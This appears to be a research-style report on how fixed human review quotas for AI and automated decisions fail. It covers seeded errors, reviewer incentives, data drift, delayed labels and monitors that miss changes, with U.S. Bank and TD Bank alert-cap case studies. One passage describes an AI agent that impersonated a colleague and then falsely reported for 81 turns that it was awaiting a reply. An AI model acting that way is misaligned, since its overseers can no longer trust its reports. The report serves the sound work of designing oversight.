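The errors that an automatic check misses may also be inherently harder for people to catch. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Reviewing only the commands that the check allowed would have added very little protection.

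### Loss of skill

Over months or years, reviewers may also lose the skill they need to recognise errors. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the work that used to provide that practice. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually becomes worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is plausible, but the article does not measure this loss of skill.

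Skill seems to help reviewers catch errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The researchers did not follow anyone over time, so they could not measure whether using AI erodes skill.

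The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, just as pilots practice flying without autopilot. In the benefits office, each caseworker could decide a few claims a week before seeing the system's decision. This would also protect those claims from automation bias, but it would take longer than a 6-minute check and use more of the review budget.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

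An office can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting some decisions it knows to be wrong, as the EDPS suggests, and measuring the share that reviewers recognise. It cannot work out this rate from ordinary reviews because it does not know about the errors its reviewers missed.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a version of this called habituation testing for people who approve an AI agent's actions. Reviewers see realistic but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. The benefits office would likewise have to make sure that no claimant received a planted refusal. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. These records are easier to collect, but they cannot show on their own whether a quick approval was a mistake.

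Suppose the office uses 10 of its 200 weekly reviews for seeded errors, which takes one of its 20 hours. If reviewers catch 8 of the 10 in the first week, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 49% to 94%. If they have caught 80 of 100 after ten weeks, the interval is 71% to 87%. The office can then estimate the system's true error rate by dividing the error rate reviewers find by their catch rate. For example, if reviewers find errors in 1.6% of randomly chosen decisions and catch 80% of seeded errors, the true error rate is about 2%, provided they rarely reject correct decisions.

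The office can also use planted errors to find out when its reviewers tire. If reviewers catch 85% of the errors planted in the first hour of a shift but 60% of those planted in the last hour, shortening review sessions may help them catch more errors than adding reviews would.

Seeded errors may also help keep the catch rate up by making errors less rare. With 10 of them, the week's 200 reviews contain about 14 errors instead of 4. Telling reviewers how they did may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the study, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for some of this improvement. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but their checks were more often relevant to the defect.

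If planting errors in the work makes reviewers more alert, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. An office that measured a rate of 80% and then stopped planting errors could not assume that its reviewers still caught 80%.

### Paying reviewers for effort

Reviewers who want to do well may still put in little effort if their pay gives them no reason to. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study organisations that pay people according to the accuracy of the final output. If the AI is wrong with probability p and a reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), the final output is right with probability

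1 − p(1 − q(e))

If 2% of items should be rejected, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. Careful work can raise this by at most two percentage points, so it hardly affects the reviewer's pay.

In a simple version of the model, the share of errors a reviewer corrects, q(e), equals their effort e, and the burden of that effort is e²/2. If the organisation pays R for each correct output, the reviewer does best by choosing e = Rp, where p is the AI's error rate. To get the reviewer to correct 80% of errors, R must be 40 when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and 400 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on measured accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

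They propose paying reviewers a bonus for correcting seeded errors, which they call sentinel tasks. If a share ρ of tasks are sentinels and the bonus for each correct one is b, the reviewer's best effort in the simple version is e = ρb. With sentinels in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 16, the reviewer corrects 80% of errors however accurate the AI is. The expected bonus is 0.64 per task, compared with nearly 40 when the organisation pays for accuracy and the AI is wrong 2% of the time.

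This is a theoretical result, and the paper's experiments use simulated reviewers. Real caseworkers usually earn a salary, and may respond more to targets, professional pride or what their manager notices than to a bonus. But an office that rewards the number of cases closed still gives them a reason to hurry, as the Robodebt targets did. In reviews where people only approve or reject, someone could also collect every bonus by rejecting everything, so the office would have to count wrongly rejected decisions too.

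### Do seeded errors resemble real ones?

Reviewers may catch planted errors and still miss the ones the system makes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed from 8% to 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. An office's reported catch rate could therefore vary widely with the errors it chose to plant.

Real failures of AI agents can be much harder to spot than a single dangerous command. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run, long before any visible symptom. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A person reviewing such a run has to notice an early mistake and connect it to evidence elsewhere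 in a long record. Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that the AI made in the past and people later corrected. Reviewers could then hardly spot a planted case except by noticing that the output was wrong, which is what the office wants them to do. Corrected mistakes are probably the best available source of seeded errors, but they leave out the kinds that everyone misses. Yin and colleagues also suggest mixing in artificial errors, which are easier to produce in large numbers.

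Even realistic seeded errors can overstate the catch rate if the office spreads them evenly over easy and difficult claims. Suppose half of all claims are easy and half are difficult. The system gets 1% of the easy ones and 3% of the difficult ones wrong, and reviewers miss 5% of errors in easy claims and 15% in difficult ones. Reviewers then miss 10% of the evenly spread seeded errors. But they miss 12.5% of the system's own errors, because three-quarters of those are in difficult claims.

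To detect this problem, Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded errors. In this example the ratio is 1.25. A ratio well above 1 means the seeded errors are too easy to stand in for the real ones. To calculate it, the office needs to review randomly chosen decisions a second time, more thoroughly, to find the errors the first reviewers missed. At a 2% error rate, a weekly sample of 200 decisions contains only about 4 errors, so collecting 100 errors would take 25 weeks of reviewing every sampled decision twice.

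## What happens to a fixed quota when conditions change?

A quota of 200 reviews a week can become inadequate even if the office completes every review. Changes in the deployment mainly affect how many outputs there are and how long each takes to check, while changes in the data affect how often the system is wrong. A new model can also change the error rate, and it makes the office's existing labels out of date.

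### More outputs, new users and longer tasks

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If usage per person stayed the same, a fixed number of reviews would have covered half the share of work that it covered about six weeks earlier. Other Anthropic data show that the share of GitHub projects using coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

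Growth in volume alone does not make a random audit less precise, but new users often bring different work. Anthropic's longest agent runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and the company suspects that a larger and more varied group of users was one reason. An error rate measured in December might therefore not apply to work done in February.

Tasks can also get longer, which raises L, the time one review takes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, where a turn is the time the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts it. If review time grew in the same proportion, a 6-minute check would take almost 11 minutes, and 20 hours would cover 111 reviews instead of 200. The median turn, however, stayed at around 45 seconds.

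Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a run of 10 steps has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a run of 50 steps has a 39% chance.

The errors can also be hard to find in a long record. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only the new name and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so a reviewer has to find those two events in a log of 201.

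People may respond to longer tasks by reviewing differently. About 20% of new users' Claude Code sessions run without any approvals, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be a sensible use of limited time, but the data do not show whether people catch more or fewer errors this way.

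### New inputs and new right answers

Researchers distinguish two main kinds of drift in data. In virtual drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer Y to any given input X stays the same. In real drift, also called concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes, which is a change in P(Y | X). Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, adds a change in P(Y), the overall share of each right answer, such as a rise in the proportion of claimants who qualify for a benefit.

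An influx of self-employed claimants would be virtual drift for the benefits office. A new rule that lowers the savings limit would be real drift, because the office should now refuse some claims that would have qualified last month. Either change can alter p, the error rate.

A change in inputs can make a system more or less accurate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, trained a model on census survey data from California to make predictions about people's income, then applied it elsewhere. The inputs in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao simulated these moves using data from 2018. A benefits office that extends its system to a second region likewise cannot tell from the claims alone whether its error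 rate will rise or fall.

The right answers usually change on a specific date, such as the day the UK's new rules ended the automatic link between Pension Credit and Winter Fuel Payment. The organisation may know about the new rule but not how many decisions it affects. Reviewers can also be slow to adapt. If they keep applying the old savings limit, they will agree with the system's outdated decisions and record them as right. They would then catch almost none of these errors, and seeded errors from before the rule change would not reveal the problem.

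### Updates and old labels

An AI system can improve quickly enough to make old labels misleading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of this may be due to changes in the product or in how staff used it, rather than in the underlying model. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured in August would have been far too high by December. Updates can also make a system worse, and the office doesn't know whether a system has improved or worsened until someone checks the new outputs.

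Suppose 5% of the office's decisions are wrong. After 12 weeks of random audits, it has 2,400 labels, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.44 percentage points. Then the supplier replaces the model. A week later, the office has only 200 labels for the new model's decisions, and the standard error is 1.5 points. If the supplier updates the model every four weeks, the office never has more than 800 current labels, so the standard error never falls below 0.77 points. To reach 0.44 points within four weeks, the office would have to do 600 reviews a week.

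The office can still use some of its old labels if its decisions are simple. If a reviewer recorded that a refusal was wrong, the claim should have been approved, so the office can run the new model on the same claim and see whether it approves. This doesn't work if the rules have changed since the review. Reusing labels is also much harder when the output is free text, because the new model will usually write something that nobody has judged.

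Another way to save labels is to review only the claims on which the old and new models disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes this as a way to certify that an update has not made a system worse. If both models approve a claim, they are both right or both wrong, so reviewing it would not show which is better. If they disagree on 3% of the week's 10,000 claims, reviewing those 300 shows which model made fewer errors that week. But this takes 30 hours, more than the office has, and it does not reveal the errors the models share. The office also has no explicit duty to do these reviews, even if the update is a substantial modification under the AI Act.

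### How quickly does an estimate go out of date?

An office whose error rate is changing has to decide how many weeks of labels to use. Including more weeks reduces sampling error by adding labels, but the older labels reflect an earlier error rate.

Suppose the office reviews B random decisions a week and averages the results from the last w weeks, while the true error rate rises by δ each week. The labels are on average about w/2 weeks old, so the estimate is about δw/2 too low. The sampling variance is v/(Bw), where v = p(1 − p). The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or about

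δ²w²/4 + v/(Bw)

A longer window makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window:

w = (2v/(Bδ²))^(1/3)

With that window, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about

1.09 × (δv/B)^(1/3)

If δ doubles, the office has to double B to keep the same precision. The table shows the effect when the error rate is around 5%.

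| Weekly rise in the error rate | Reviews a week | Window | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 200 | 12 weeks (best) | 0.54 points |
| 0.4 points | 200 | 12 weeks (unchanged) | 2.4 points |
| 0.4 points | 200 | 3 weeks (best) | 1.07 points |
| 0.4 points | 1,600 | 1.5 weeks (best) | 0.54 points |

When drift becomes eight times as fast, an office that keeps its 12-week average underestimates the error rate by about 2.4 points. Shortening the window to 3 weeks removes most of the added inaccuracy without extra reviews, but the estimate's typical error is still twice the original 0.54 points. Getting back to 0.54 points takes 1,600 reviews a week, which require 160 hours instead of 20.

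Precise estimates also require more reviews under drift. Halving the typical error in an estimate of the error rate takes four times as many reviews if the rate is constant, but eight times as many if it drifts steadily, because labels help only while they are recent.

The cube root also appears in more general theory. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a learner that receives one observation at a time from a source that changes by at most Δ between observations. If the learner uses the last r observations, its sampling error shrinks as 1/√r and its drift error grows as rΔ. With the best r, the total error grows as the cube root of Δ, and earlier research had shown that no method can improve on this rate in general.

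Mazzetto and Upfal also show how to choose the window without knowing how fast the drift is. Their algorithm starts with the latest observations and doubles the window until results from the longer and shorter windows differ too much. The error is then within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. An office could use the same idea to shorten its window in time, but that would get it to the third row of the table, not the fourth.

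This illustrative table assumes that the drift is steady and in one direction, and that reviewers recognise every error. It also holds v fixed, although an error rate that rises by 0.4 points a week would double from 5% to 10% in about three months. If the office knew that the rise was linear, it could estimate the rate better by fitting a line to its weekly results than by averaging them. If the error rate moved up and down at random, the number of reviews needed for constant precision would grow with the square of the typical weekly step, which is worse than under steady drift.

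Experiments also support discarding old data under drift. *Pay Only for Disagreement* compared confidence intervals that used all the data so far with intervals that restarted every 2,000 outputs, both with a target miss rate of 5%. Under gradual simulated drift, the intervals based on all the data missed the running average 6.3% of the time, while the restarted ones missed their own window's average 0.01% of the time. Under sudden bursts of change, the rates were 15.6% and 6.5%. The restarted intervals exceeded the target because of bursts shorter than the window, and a shorter window would have needed more labels.

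### Alarms that use no labels

Labels take reviewer time, but the office already has every claim on file. It could therefore monitor the claims automatically and keep its quota of 200 unless the claims start to look different. This can detect virtual drift, but not real drift that occurs without virtual drift.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) proves that if the distribution of a system's inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic an alarm computes from them, even if the right answers change. Suppose the savings limit falls but the same kinds of people keep applying. Their ages, incomes and savings look the same as before, so the alarm is no more likely to go off, even though the system keeps approving people who no longer qualify.

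The system's confidence doesn't help detect the change either, because an unchanged model computes it from the same inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, proves that when only the right answers change, no way of combining the model's error scores detects the change better than chance. Some companies use confidence scores to estimate accuracy when they lack labels, but Solozobov warns that these estimates are typically too high after real drift.

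Solozobov tested three kinds of monitoring that don't need labels, tracking the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty on 590,540 online card transactions from a six-month period. The monitors detected simulated changes in the inputs in all five monthly test periods, but missed changes in the right answers in all five. They were certain to miss these changes because Solozobov had kept the inputs the same. The experiment therefore cannot show how often real drift happens without a visible change in the inputs. Such drift is likely in fraud, since fraudsters try to make their transactions look normal.

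Alarms can also fail when the inputs do change. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of flagged cases that were real) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. Monitoring the software itself would not help, because a model can get worse while its processor and memory use look normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026).

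A harmless change can also use up the review budget. In one of Cao's methods, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, and the method raises an alarm only on the basis of the labels. After the move to DC, where the model became more accurate, this method requested over 99.7% of all labels. For the benefits office, that would be more than 9,970 reviews in a week, about fifty times its budget.

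Still, the inputs can help a monitor decide when to label outputs. Without them, a monitor that labels a share b of outputs may have to wait about 1/b outputs for its next label after a change. Cao proves that, when labels are scarce, no rule based only on past labels can avoid a delay of this size in the worst case, on top of the time it takes to collect evidence. In tests with harmful input shifts, the best of three label-only rules usually took between 3.4 and 19.5 times as long to detect the change as a rule that used the inputs to trigger labeling, and the gap grew as the labeling budget shrank.

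The input trigger did much worse when Cao changed the right answers but not the inputs. It failed to detect the change within 200,000 outputs in 153 to 500 of 500 runs, depending on the task and the budget. The main label-only rule failed in at most 2 of 500 runs. A hybrid that split the budget between the two approaches detected input shifts almost as fast as the trigger, and it missed at most 49 of the 500 changes in the right answers.

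Quotas that adjust to changes in the inputs have the same weakness. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) sets the number of labels according to how much drift a detector finds in unlabelled network traffic. Such a rule would not increase the number of labels if the right answers changed but the inputs did not. *MLDemon* (2021) instead combines unlabelled data with a few expert labels.

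### Late labels

A caseworker can label a decision in 6 minutes if the file contains everything needed to judge it, but the file is often incomplete. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a fraud that a bank confirms only after a dispute, a diagnosis that depends on laboratory results, and a loan default that happens months after the lender's decision.

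Labels that arrive late make the estimate out of date, and they can also bias it if the delay depends on the system's decision or the correct answer. For example, people who wrongly lose a benefit may appeal, but people who wrongly receive one have little reason to complain. An office that relied on appeals for its labels would therefore learn about wrong refusals late and miss most wrong approvals.

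Delay also limits what extra reviews can achieve. If labels arrive d weeks late, they are on average d + w/2 weeks old, and the estimate is too low by δ(d + w/2). With a rise of 0.4 points a week and a delay of four weeks, the estimate is at least 1.6 points too low, however many decisions the office reviews. Solozobov calls the time before labels arrive a "blind period". In regulated finance, where new software also has to pass slow internal checks, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

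In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, an alarm went off when precision dropped by more than 5%. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm lagged several steps behind the drift, and when they arrived a month late, it never went off. But the simulation covered only about 33 days, so few of the month-late labels could arrive before it ended. A longer test would probably have triggered the alarm eventually, after many more wrong decisions.

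A percentage quota can delay reviews when the number of claims rises. If claims rise to 15,000 a week, a 2% quota selects 300 decisions a week, but the office has time to review only 200. After eight weeks, 800 selected decisions are waiting. If reviewers take them in order, each newly selected decision waits four weeks, so the audit describes the system as it was a month ago.

### Targeted review after a change

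Fixed thresholds can misdirect reviewers after a model update. Suppose the office reviews every decision with confidence below 80%, which used to be 200 a week. The new model assigns higher confidence to every decision, and only 80 a week now fall below the threshold. Reviewers have 12 hours to spare, and the system seems to have improved even if it makes as many errors as before. If reviewers check the 200 least confident decisions instead, they stay busy but still miss any new errors the model makes with high confidence.

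In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) measured how much this matters for software that detects network attacks. They trained detectors without examples of one type of attack, then added that type to the test data. Reviewers could check 10% of the cases. The baseline sent them the cases the detector was least certain about, which leaves out new attacks that the detector confidently labels as harmless.

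Their method, PairAudit, looks for unusual relationships between the detector's prediction for a case and its predictions for connected cases. It works in three steps:

1. It proposes replacing up to a third of the baseline queue with cases that look unusual in this way.
2. Reviewers check random pairs, each with one proposed case and one that it would replace.
3. If the proposed cases contain more errors, PairAudit adopts the remaining replacements. Otherwise it keeps the old queue.

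All reviews in the second step count towards the budget. The table gives the average number of errors corrected on the four main tasks. It includes Trust Score, an older method that checks how close a case is to known examples of its predicted class.

| Unseen attack and dataset | Reviews | Least certain first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers, UNSW | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
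| Hulk, CICIDS | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| RDOS, X-IIoTID | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| XSS, TON | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

With the same number of reviews, PairAudit corrected between 21% and 77% more errors than the baseline. Keeping an old selection rule after new kinds of cases appear can therefore leave many errors uncorrected that the same amount of review could have fixed. PairAudit isn't necessarily the best replacement, since Trust Score corrected more errors than PairAudit on two of the four tasks, though fewer than the baseline on the other two. On the X-IIoTID task, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors than the baseline on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on familiar cases.

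Checking pairs first can prevent a bad change to the queue. On a task outside security, the proposed replacements were worse than the original queue, and PairAudit rejected them in all 1,800 runs. It corrected 1,097 errors, compared with 1,120 for the baseline. Adopting the replacements without checking would have corrected 863.

Tao and Jiang chose their tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. The method also needs many reviews. In the main tests, its decisions used an average of 36 to 72 pairs. With 200 reviews, the benefits office would have only five pairs at the first check, and at a 2% error rate most pairs would probably contain no errors.

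### A label budget for shifting inputs

PairAudit is meant to correct errors while the detector stays the same. Labels can also be used to retrain a system as its inputs change, and theory gives a rough idea of how many labels are needed. *Active Online Learning with Hidden Shifting Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that receives a stream of T inputs from several domains, such as news topics. The learner doesn't know which domain an input belongs to or when a new domain will appear. It makes a prediction for each input and then decides whether to use one of its B labels on it.

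They measure performance by regret, the learner's total extra squared error compared with the best fixed predictor. If the learner requests labels at random, its regret is at most about

dT/B

where d is the number of independent ways in which the inputs can vary. Their algorithm, QuFUR, is more likely to request a label the less the input resembles those it already has labels for. Its regret is at most about

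(Σ √(d_u T_u))² / B

where the sum runs over the domains, T_u is the number of inputs from domain u, and d_u is the number of ways in which those inputs vary. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

QuFUR's advantage over random labelling is largest when the domains are very different. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs come from a complicated domain with d_u = 100, and the other 9,900 come from a simple domain that varies in only one way. The bound is then 1,000,000/B for random labelling and about 39,800/B for QuFUR, which is about 25 times smaller. QuFUR divides its labels about equally between the two domains, even though the simple one has 99 times as many inputs.

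Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a wide range of budgets and domains, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the same number of inputs comes from twice as many domains of equal size and complexity, the bound doubles under a fixed quota, and the learner needs twice as many labels to bring it back down. A benefits system that takes on new kinds of claim may therefore need more labels to learn them, even if the total number of claims stays the same.

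In experiments on simulated data, product reviews, handwritten digits and school portraits, QuFUR had lower total error than random labelling for the same number of labels. It also did better than requesting every label until the budget ran out. The researchers deliberately chose domains of very different lengths, where their theory predicts the largest savings. In other set-ups they describe QuFUR only as competitive.

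QuFUR measures uncertainty by how unfamiliar an input is, which a detector's own confidence may not reflect. That should help with new kinds of input, but the theory assumes that one predictor is right for every domain and that the right answers never change. If the savings limit fell, the claims would be as familiar as before, so QuFUR would not request more labels. It would probably be worse than random labelling at detecting the new rule.

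### When a fixed quota remains adequate

A fixed number of reviews can be enough for years if its purpose is to measure the error rate and the rate changes slowly. Rearranging the formula for the typical error gives the fastest drift that a quota can follow:

δ = Bε³/(1.3v)

where ε is the typical error the office will accept. With 200 reviews a week, an error rate near 5% and an acceptable error of one point, the error rate can move by up to 0.32 points a week. If the office wants the estimate to be within half a point, the limit is only 0.04 points a week. The number of claims does not appear in the formula, so growth by itself is a problem only if the office also wants to correct a constant share of the errors.

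The formula applies only if the 200 reviews are random, careful and prompt. If 150 of them go to high-scoring decisions, B falls to 50 and the office can follow only a quarter of the drift. Longer files can also reduce B unless reviewers get more hours. Either model updates must be rare compared with the window (12 weeks in the slow-drift example), or the office must be able to reuse its old labels.

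It is unclear how often real systems meet these conditions. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies on responsible AI in production and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic settings or over long periods. An office therefore has little outside evidence about how fast its error rate is likely to change and must rely mostly on its own past audits.

A quota can also remain adequate after its estimates become less precise, if the error rate is far enough from the level at which the office would act. Suppose the rate is 5% and starts rising by 0.4 points a week. If the office would suspend the system at 10%, it has about 12 weeks to notice the rise, and a typical estimation error of 1.07 points is small enough for it to do so. If it would suspend the system at 6%, it has two and a half weeks. When the true rate reached 6%, a three-week average would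 be about 5.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, so the office could easily miss that the rate had reached the threshold.

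## What happened where review was fixed by quota?

Banks and medical laboratories rationed human review long before today's AI systems existed, and official documents describe the results of some of their quotas. These records overrepresent failures, because a bank whose quota works well has no reason to appear in a court filing. They show how a quota can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often quotas fail.

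### U.S. Bank's cap on alerts

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. A large bank has far too many transactions for people to read, so it runs software that raises alerts about unusual ones. An investigator reviews each alert and decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the government. This is targeted review, so a transaction that triggers no alert normally gets no review.

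The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes how U.S. Bank, the fifth largest in the country, ran a system in which review was fixed by quota between 2004 and 2014. The bank's parent company accepted the account as accurate in a 2018 agreement that deferred its prosecution.

The software had two parts. One scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of choosing a risk score and reviewing everything above it. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. The other part was a set of 22 rules, called queries, that looked for particular warning signs. The bank usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for the queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it also capped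 the number of alerts from the six queries that produced the most.

When the number of alerts is fixed, the score a transaction needs to trigger one rises as the bank grows, so investigators no longer see some transactions they would have reviewed before.

U.S. Bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In December 2009, the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He projected that suspicious activity reports for the year would be up 47% from 2007 and law enforcement inquiries up 123%, while staffing had risen by 15.6%. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

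In the capacity condition, V was growing much faster than C. The bank kept the two in balance by limiting the software to as many alerts as the investigators could handle, so a shortfall never appeared in its own figures.

### Testing just below the cut-off

The bank did have a way to find out what it was missing because of the caps. From at least 2007, investigators also reviewed a small sample of cases that fell just short of the cut-off for an alert. If few of these turned out to be suspicious, the cut-off was probably low enough.

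By October 2009, they had tested 47 such cases in that year's monthly checks, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. The officer's memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. If the bank picked the cases at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 50%, so even this small sample showed that the cut-off was too high. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported rates of 30% to 80% for the four queries tested over the past year. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury bureau that enforces the reporting rules, puts the average at 50%.

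Staff wanted to lower the cut-offs but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012 instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers in question would eventually cross the cut-off anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the cut-off.

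Tests of this kind show the yield from alerts just below the cut-off, which is what a bank needs to know when deciding whether to hire another investigator. They are a poor guide to alerts further down. When U.S. Bank later re-examined old transactions, 24,179 additional alerts led to 2,121 reports, a rate of 9%. A lower rate would be expected for cases further from the cut-off, but the comparison is rough because those alerts also came from failings other than the caps.

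### How the cap survived

The bank's own staff noticed the problem first, but little changed. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, had repeatedly warned against fitting the monitoring to the number of staff. The bank gave the OCC documents in 2008 and 2010 that included some of its monthly alert targets, but it did not disclose that it based these targets on its resources, even when the OCC asked how it managed alerts.

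A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the limit of 500 alerts a month soon after arriving in 2012. In February 2013, the bank replaced it with a fixed score threshold, but chose one that would produce about the same number of alerts. The monthly total then varied between 380 and 610. The caps on queries stayed until 2014.

Other rules had the same effect, though they were not explicit caps. FinCEN describes one that stopped a query from raising an alert about an account that had already had one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 check of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. The bank also used a "triage" process for wire transfers. In June 2013, over 57,000 customers triggered wire alerts, though some may be duplicates. The bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them, probably under 0.2%.

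In 2014, a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found evidence that it was capping alerts. The new anti-money-laundering officer then learned that the OCC had never known about the practice, contrary to what the former compliance chief had told him. He raised the matter with a new chief risk officer, who had the bank hire outside lawyers to investigate. A consultant sampled 68 accounts that queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and could not find a reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The bank had found almost the same rate in its own tests five years earlier.

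Under an order from the OCC, the bank reviewed old transactions and filed the reports it had missed. FinCEN breaks those reports down by cause.

| Cause | Reports filed late | Value of the transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, examined separately | 541 | over $90 million |
| Transfers through a money transmitter | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | 162 | over $380 million |

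Suppressed alerts (the first two rows) account for 72% of the reports but less than half of the money. Each re-examination covered periods of about six months, while the capping lasted at least five years, so the bank probably failed to file many more reports than those counted here.

U.S. Bancorp's penalties across all agencies totaled $613 million, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that the company agreed to pay $528 million of this, including a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC penalty. The Federal Reserve (2018) lists the OCC penalty separately, along with a $185 million FinCEN penalty that added only $70 million because the rest overlapped with the $528 million. The penalties also covered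 inaccurate cash reports and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending scheme, so the $613 million was not for the caps alone.

The bank replaced the software and spent more than $200 million on its programme. By 2018 it had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times the number of investigators in 2012. The manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, now tells them to check that a bank does not tailor the volume of alerts "solely to meet existing staffing levels". A bank must therefore assess its risks first and staff accordingly, although "solely" leaves some room to consider capacity.

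The comparison with current AI systems has limits. U.S. Bank's rules changed only when its staff changed them, whereas a supplier can replace a language model overnight. The bank's scores also ranked every transaction, so it was clear which ones fell just below the cut-off, but many language-model systems give no usable score. Finally, deliberate concealment kept the cap in place longer than an honest mistake would have.

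### TD Bank's fixed budget

TD Bank capped budgets rather than setting a number of alerts to review. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* on TD Bank, which the bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2024, describes a "flat cost paradigm" under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. The bank spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

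TD Bank also added no new rules to its monitoring software from 2014 to late 2022, and it removed at least nine. The software did not check most payments, including domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or $18.3 trillion. Many of these were low-risk, but the software could not alert investigators to any that were suspicious.

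New products widened the gap in monitoring. TD Bank started offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in April 2017 but did not monitor it until March 2020. In August 2020, it added Zelle payments to two existing monitoring scenarios for wire transfers, which flagged personal accounts with more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days. Customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so Zelle payments alone could hardly ever trigger an alert. The bank nevertheless told the OCC in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle.

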